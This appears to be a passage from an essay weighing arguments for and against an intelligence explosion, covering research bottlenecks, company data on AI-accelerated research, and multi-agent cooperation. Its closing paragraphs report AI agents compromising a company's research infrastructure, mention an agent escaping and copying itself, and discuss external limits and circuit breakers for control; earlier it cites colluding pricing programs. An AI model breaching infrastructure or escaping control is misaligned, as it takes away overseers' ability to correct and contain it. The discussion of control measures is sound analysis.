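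Chollet claimed that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with an example about coins. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for predicting a coin that may be biased, gives this chance of heads after M heads and N tails:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

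The rule starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, raises it to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and eventually learns the bias of any coin. If every possible sequence of flips were equally likely, it would do no better than guessing, because even a thousand heads would be no evidence about the next flip. But the real world is full of patterns, and people can learn more of them than the rule can. They would soon notice a repeating "heads, tails, tails", whereas the rule would only learn that heads comes up a third of the time. Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world like ours. This answers the objection from the theorem, although how general a mind is still depends on which environments we count, as it did with Legg and Hutter's measure.

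Chollet also wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even learn to use the arms. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon and learned to fly aeroplanes, and could probably learn to control an octopus-shaped robot from a console. If an AI took three days to learn to use such a body, it would depend on the world for those three days but would hardly be delayed. Yudkowsky was right that a mind can need *some* experience without needing so much that it cannot improve quickly.

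Chollet also cited children who grow up without human company and never develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky compared this with sight. The visual part of the brain develops badly in the dark, but only because our ancestors always had light, so natural selection never favored brains that could develop without it. The failure doesn't show how much information the light supplies. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go in three days without any human games and became far better than any person. Go has complete rules, as chess does, so the example is a poor guide to science. Language models are a better test, and they support both men. They needed an enormous amount of human culture, as Chollet would have expected, but they absorbed it much faster than any child could.

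Chollet argued that if the brain mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that had seemed unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains are very similar in size, speed and design. The smartest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but nobody would infer from this that humans can't reach the Moon. This is a good objection to using the range of human ability to judge what is possible, even if humans owe part of their lead over chimpanzees to culture.

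Chollet then observed that no individual could build a superhuman AI, because it takes a whole civilisation, and concluded that no AI could build a better AI by itself either. Yudkowsky replied that single programs had surpassed human civilisation at chess and Go, despite its centuries of effort. Anyone who thinks designing AI is different has to explain why.

Yudkowsky's reply about science is less convincing. Chollet claimed that scientific progress has been roughly linear despite ever better tools, because each improvement runs into new bottlenecks. Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed about recent science. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back "a single unified agent". This argument relies on a unified mind, although he had said at the start that a hundred agents would do as well. A large population of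 AI researchers might need managers, reviewers and rules about who can use which computers, and might develop some of the same problems.

### A new kind of society

Evans and colleagues agree with Chollet that human intelligence is collective, but they see this as a reason to expect another explosion. They argue that every earlier leap came from a new social unit rather than better individual brains. Primates' intelligence increased with the size of their groups. Language let people build on knowledge they had not worked out themselves, and writing and law created institutions that outlasted their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and Evans and colleagues consider the accounting system more intelligent than he was.

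Primates fit this theory less well than the scribe does. Researchers who link intelligence to group size usually compare brains, and primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Individual brains seem to have improved too, even if social life was the reason.

Evans and colleagues imagine the next leap in intelligence involving agents that copy themselves. An agent with a hard problem could make several copies, give each a part of the problem and combine their results. Any copy that got stuck could do the same. People would also belong to this society of agents, sometimes directing many agents and sometimes sharing one. The society would grow as a city does, with no single mind in charge.

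In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue for focusing on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, because they have more knowledge and better tools. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a similar distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology.

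Narayanan and Kapoor infer that better AI will make people more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. They allow exceptions such as chess, where speed is decisive and a human partner can do little better than accept the computer's moves. But they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

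Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has become harder to believe. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI beat debate champions and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. A donation costs money, but people often give willingly, so this isn't quite the test that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Still, the result suggests that skilled people were not already close to the limit of persuasion.

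Comparing AI with people who have AI also assumes that the AI will help them. If people can do no better than accept its suggestions, as in chess, the power of the combination comes almost entirely from the machine. People keep that power as long as the machine does what they want.

Someone who expects an explosion can accept nearly everything Chollet and Evans say about society, because many copies of an AI, with tools and records, are a society. Early in 2026 Dean Ball predicted, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, that the effective workforce of each leading AI company would grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. In Chalmers's version of the argument, G could measure the programming ability of this whole population. If each population can build a better one, an explosion doesn't require any single member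 to be a genius. It would then still be possible under a social theory of intelligence, but the ability that grew would be the population's rather than a single mind's.

Anyone using the theory to rule out an intelligence explosion would have to identify something that a society of AIs lacks. It might lack variety, since copies of a model share many of their mistakes. Having so many researchers may also make it harder for new ideas to gain attention. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. A million AI researchers could make this worse if they all read and wrote for the same literature. But developers could assign some of them to work on unpopular ideas, which is difficult to arrange with people because they have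 to consider their careers.

A society of AIs might also have to wait for slower things outside it, such as experiments, new chips or human decisions. The effect of this kind of dependence is easier to calculate.

### What the slow part costs

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI makes 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster and the other 20 no faster. The 80 days become 0.8, the 20 stay as they are, and the project takes 20.8 days. It is therefore only about 4.8 times faster, even though most of the work is 100 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

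speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that work is 100 times faster | Speed-up if that work takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | **4.8** | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

The last column shows the maximum speedup that the slow part allows. Chollet was right that such limits exist, but even a fivefold limit would let researchers make twenty years of progress in four, and the slow part may shrink.

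*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI can improve. It can become more efficient, doing more research with the same computing power, or more capable, taking over tasks that only people could do before. If AI does 80 per cent of the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project goes 4.8 times faster. Making AI ten times more efficient raises that only to just under 5, while reducing the part that needs people from 20 to 10 per cent raises it to 9.2. If AI kept halving that part, the maximum speed-up would keep doubling, from 5 to 10, 20, 40 and so on. An explosion is therefore possible even when every project includes some slow work, provided each generation of AI makes the slow part smaller.

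The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out another kind of slow work, waiting for computers. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, and adding AI labour doesn't make the chips run faster. Yudkowsky considered this in 2017 and guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster. If the research steps stayed the same, a 50-fold speedup would require about 98 per cent of the work to be thinking. But Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to change the steps by choosing smaller experiments that finished sooner.

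### Thinking instead of testing

Better thinking can replace some experiments. A good researcher may see that an idea will fail, test it on a small model first, or find the bug before the expensive run begins. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like cars and drivers, and it increases as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Let T be the amount of thinking and C the amount of computing power. If the two matter equally at the start, a common formula for research output is:

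R = (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 0, R becomes the smaller of T and C. When σ is 1, economists use √(T × C) instead. Suppose T and C both start at 1, then AI multiplies thinking by 100 while computing power stays the same:

| Elasticity, σ | Research output | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

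The same hundredfold increase in thinking may raise research output thirtyfold or not at all. Chollet's bottleneck would stop an explosion driven by thinking alone if σ is well below 1, but not if it is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, and got two opposite answers. In their basic model, computing power and labour came out as good substitutes. When they allowed for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, σ was close to 0. A company with ten times as much computing power as before can run no more full-sized experiments if its largest models also need ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu warn that they had limited data on computing power and wages. Their result also depends on how often an idea has to be tested at full size,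 and better AI researchers might learn to need fewer such tests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds several more possible shortages to the model. Better algorithms can directly help researchers find further algorithms. They also produce more capable AI, which can look for further algorithms itself. This second loop may weaken if there are too few people for the tasks AI can't do, too little data, or too little computing power to run experiments, run the AI researchers or train new models. A company can move chips between these uses, but a chip running an AI researcher cannot test the researcher's idea at the same time.

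Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimated that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, this would correspond to a k between 0.1 and 0.2. A gain of 100 units would bring another 10 to 20, then 1 to 4, and the gains would soon die out. Naam, a futurist who expects very rapid AI progress, acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that better data could prove him wrong.

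### Inside the companies

Some data now come from the companies themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | **46%** |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | **35%** |

The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. This unevenness matters because of Amdahl's law, since people end up spending their time on whatever the agents do badly. OpenAI had made the same point in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which expected the least automatable tasks to become bottlenecks and computing power to matter more as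 other bottlenecks disappear.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could also come from researchers learning which tasks to give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The article adds that OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the company's latest models, with exceptions in the early stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher said that one of his ideas began to work well only after Codex, the company's coding agent, suggested a change.

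By October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, about 11 times as much as in May. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the researchers gave median answers of 40 per cent of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest the agents are already replacing a good deal of human labour.

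The effect on the models themselves is harder to see in OpenAI's figures. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models' scores on a capabilities index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to OpenAI's version of the index. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the index, estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17 per cent higher, but because the two periods overlap, the difference may understate any recent acceleration.

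METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found a larger effect there. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

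In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Even so, the estimate is compatible with an overall speedup of 1.9 times. By Amdahl's law, that is the result if only about half of the total work becomes 12 times faster.

If METR is right, Chollet was wrong to say that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. A large amount of extra thinking, almost all of it artificial, seems to have nearly doubled the rate of progress. But a doubling is not yet an explosion, and people still direct the research. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published report. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check,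 so it might exaggerate the improvement.

Observers draw different conclusions from these figures. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts fully automatic self-improvement less than a year away. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmarks, and that data from OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in messy research. They disagree largely about whether the slow part of research will keep shrinking. Neither argument depends on whether the thinking takes place in one mind or in thousands.

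### Three assumptions about other people

The social view may matter more for safety than for speed. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers train and test AI as though it would be the only active thing in the world. They attack three assumptions:

- *Exogeneity*: what happens in the environment does not depend on how the system has learned to behave.
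- *Stationarity*: the world in which people use the system will be like the one in its training data.
- *Singleton framing*: the system is the only real decision-maker, and everyone else is part of the scenery, to be predicted like the weather.

The usual mathematical model of a learning agent builds in the first assumption. In this model, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s will turn into situation s′ if the agent takes action a, whatever general policy, π, the agent follows. But once people and other programs notice the policy, their reactions make the probability depend on it, so P has to become P_π.

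Trivedi and colleagues imagine competing AI services that book restaurant tables. To add some numbers, suppose a restaurant has 60 tables and every booking has always led to a meal. One service discovers that it can get its customers more seats by making two bookings for each of them and cancelling one at the last minute. When all the services do this, half the bookings are false, so the restaurant starts accepting 120. A booking no longer guarantees a table, and customers are worse off even though every service did what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy self-undermining, because exploiting a regularity gives other people a reason to change it.

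This solipsism is different from Fodor's. Fodor left the world out of a description of the mind, while Trivedi and colleagues object to leaving other agents out of a system's training. Even a very cooperative machine could satisfy Fodor's formality condition, because it would represent whatever it inferred about other agents as internal symbols.

The argument does not quite justify its title. Developers can train a system against opponents that adapt, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, and a superintelligence might foresee how restaurants would respond. Trivedi and colleagues partly avoid this objection by describing the extreme case as a system that can predict everything except responses to its own deployment. Their stronger point is that honest booking and false booking may both be stable, since each service does best by doing what the others do. A service that correctly predicts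 that the others will make false bookings will make them too, so better prediction does not move the services to the better arrangement. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a society chooses between such arrangements and revises its choice.

They conclude that aligning each system, which means making it pursue the goals its designers intend, isn't enough. They cite pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without communicating with one another. Customers could overpay even if each program did what its owner intended.

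Evans and colleagues propose to align agents through institutions instead. They compare the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt it can work for billions of agents. A courtroom functions because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In the same way, a labour department's AI could check whether a company's hiring program discriminates, and a court's AI could check another government system's risk assessments, so that no AI would regulate itself.

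Such institutions could deal with false bookings, for example by charging a deposit. They may work less well when the agents are copies. A human judge and a defendant are different people with different interests, but one model could fill both roles, and a flaw in it would then affect both. Evans and colleagues say that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to perform its role, but identity matters a great deal for checks and balances. Someone would have to make sure that the auditor was not another copy of the system it was auditing.

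### Flocks and single birds

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, worries that advanced AI services will connect apps, search engines and household devices into one or more "global brains" without anyone setting out to build them. She expects people to be nodes that both send and receive information. Someone who scrolls through social media already does this in a small way, because the platform learns from each click and chooses what to show next. Heylighen hoped his global brain would make humanity wiser, but Schneider thinks the systems she describes could also help governments watch their citizens or companies manipulate their users.

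Competing organisations will design the parts of such a network, and those parts may interact to produce behaviour that none of the organisations intended. Schneider compares studying one chatbot at a time with studying a single bird to explain how flocks move. She cites an early example of surprising interaction, an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents playing hide-and-seek began to hoard objects to gain an advantage. The experiment shows that competition can produce unplanned strategies, but not that many separate services would combine into one agent with goals of its own. Schneider admits that it is hard to tell whether a global brain exists.

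She also foresees what she calls the network identification problem. Several networks might use the same app for different purposes, so that even specialists could not say where one person's network begins and ends. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, and leaving that question open has done little practical harm, but a regulator who wanted to switch off a dangerous network would need to know its boundaries.

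A single AI system could still be dangerous even if minds are not self-contained. People depend on their society for almost everything they know, yet one person with the right access can poison a water supply. Similarly, an AI that learned its skills from human culture and uses computers that people built could do great damage. It would need only enough ability and access for one harmful act, which could be far less than it would need to outperform humanity as a whole.

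Critics of the single-mind picture mostly accept this. Schneider agrees that people might have only one chance to control a superintelligence. Trivedi and colleagues say the older worry about a powerful system with the wrong goal has merit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that even an obscure company's failure to control an AI might lead to catastrophe, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself.

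Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between intelligence and power suggests reducing the danger by limiting what a capable system can reach. They take from computer security the rule that a program should have access only to what its task requires, and from safety engineering the circuit breaker, which stops a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI's power are and should be outside the AI, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Such limits would control a system through the same dependence on its surroundings that Chollet saw as an obstacle to an explosion.

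OpenAI had to use that kind of control in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that its training relied on and later restored it with tighter restrictions. The agents had got past the company's defences without a planet-wide network, but they depended on a service that people could turn off. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI moved work on the model to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power for models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity.
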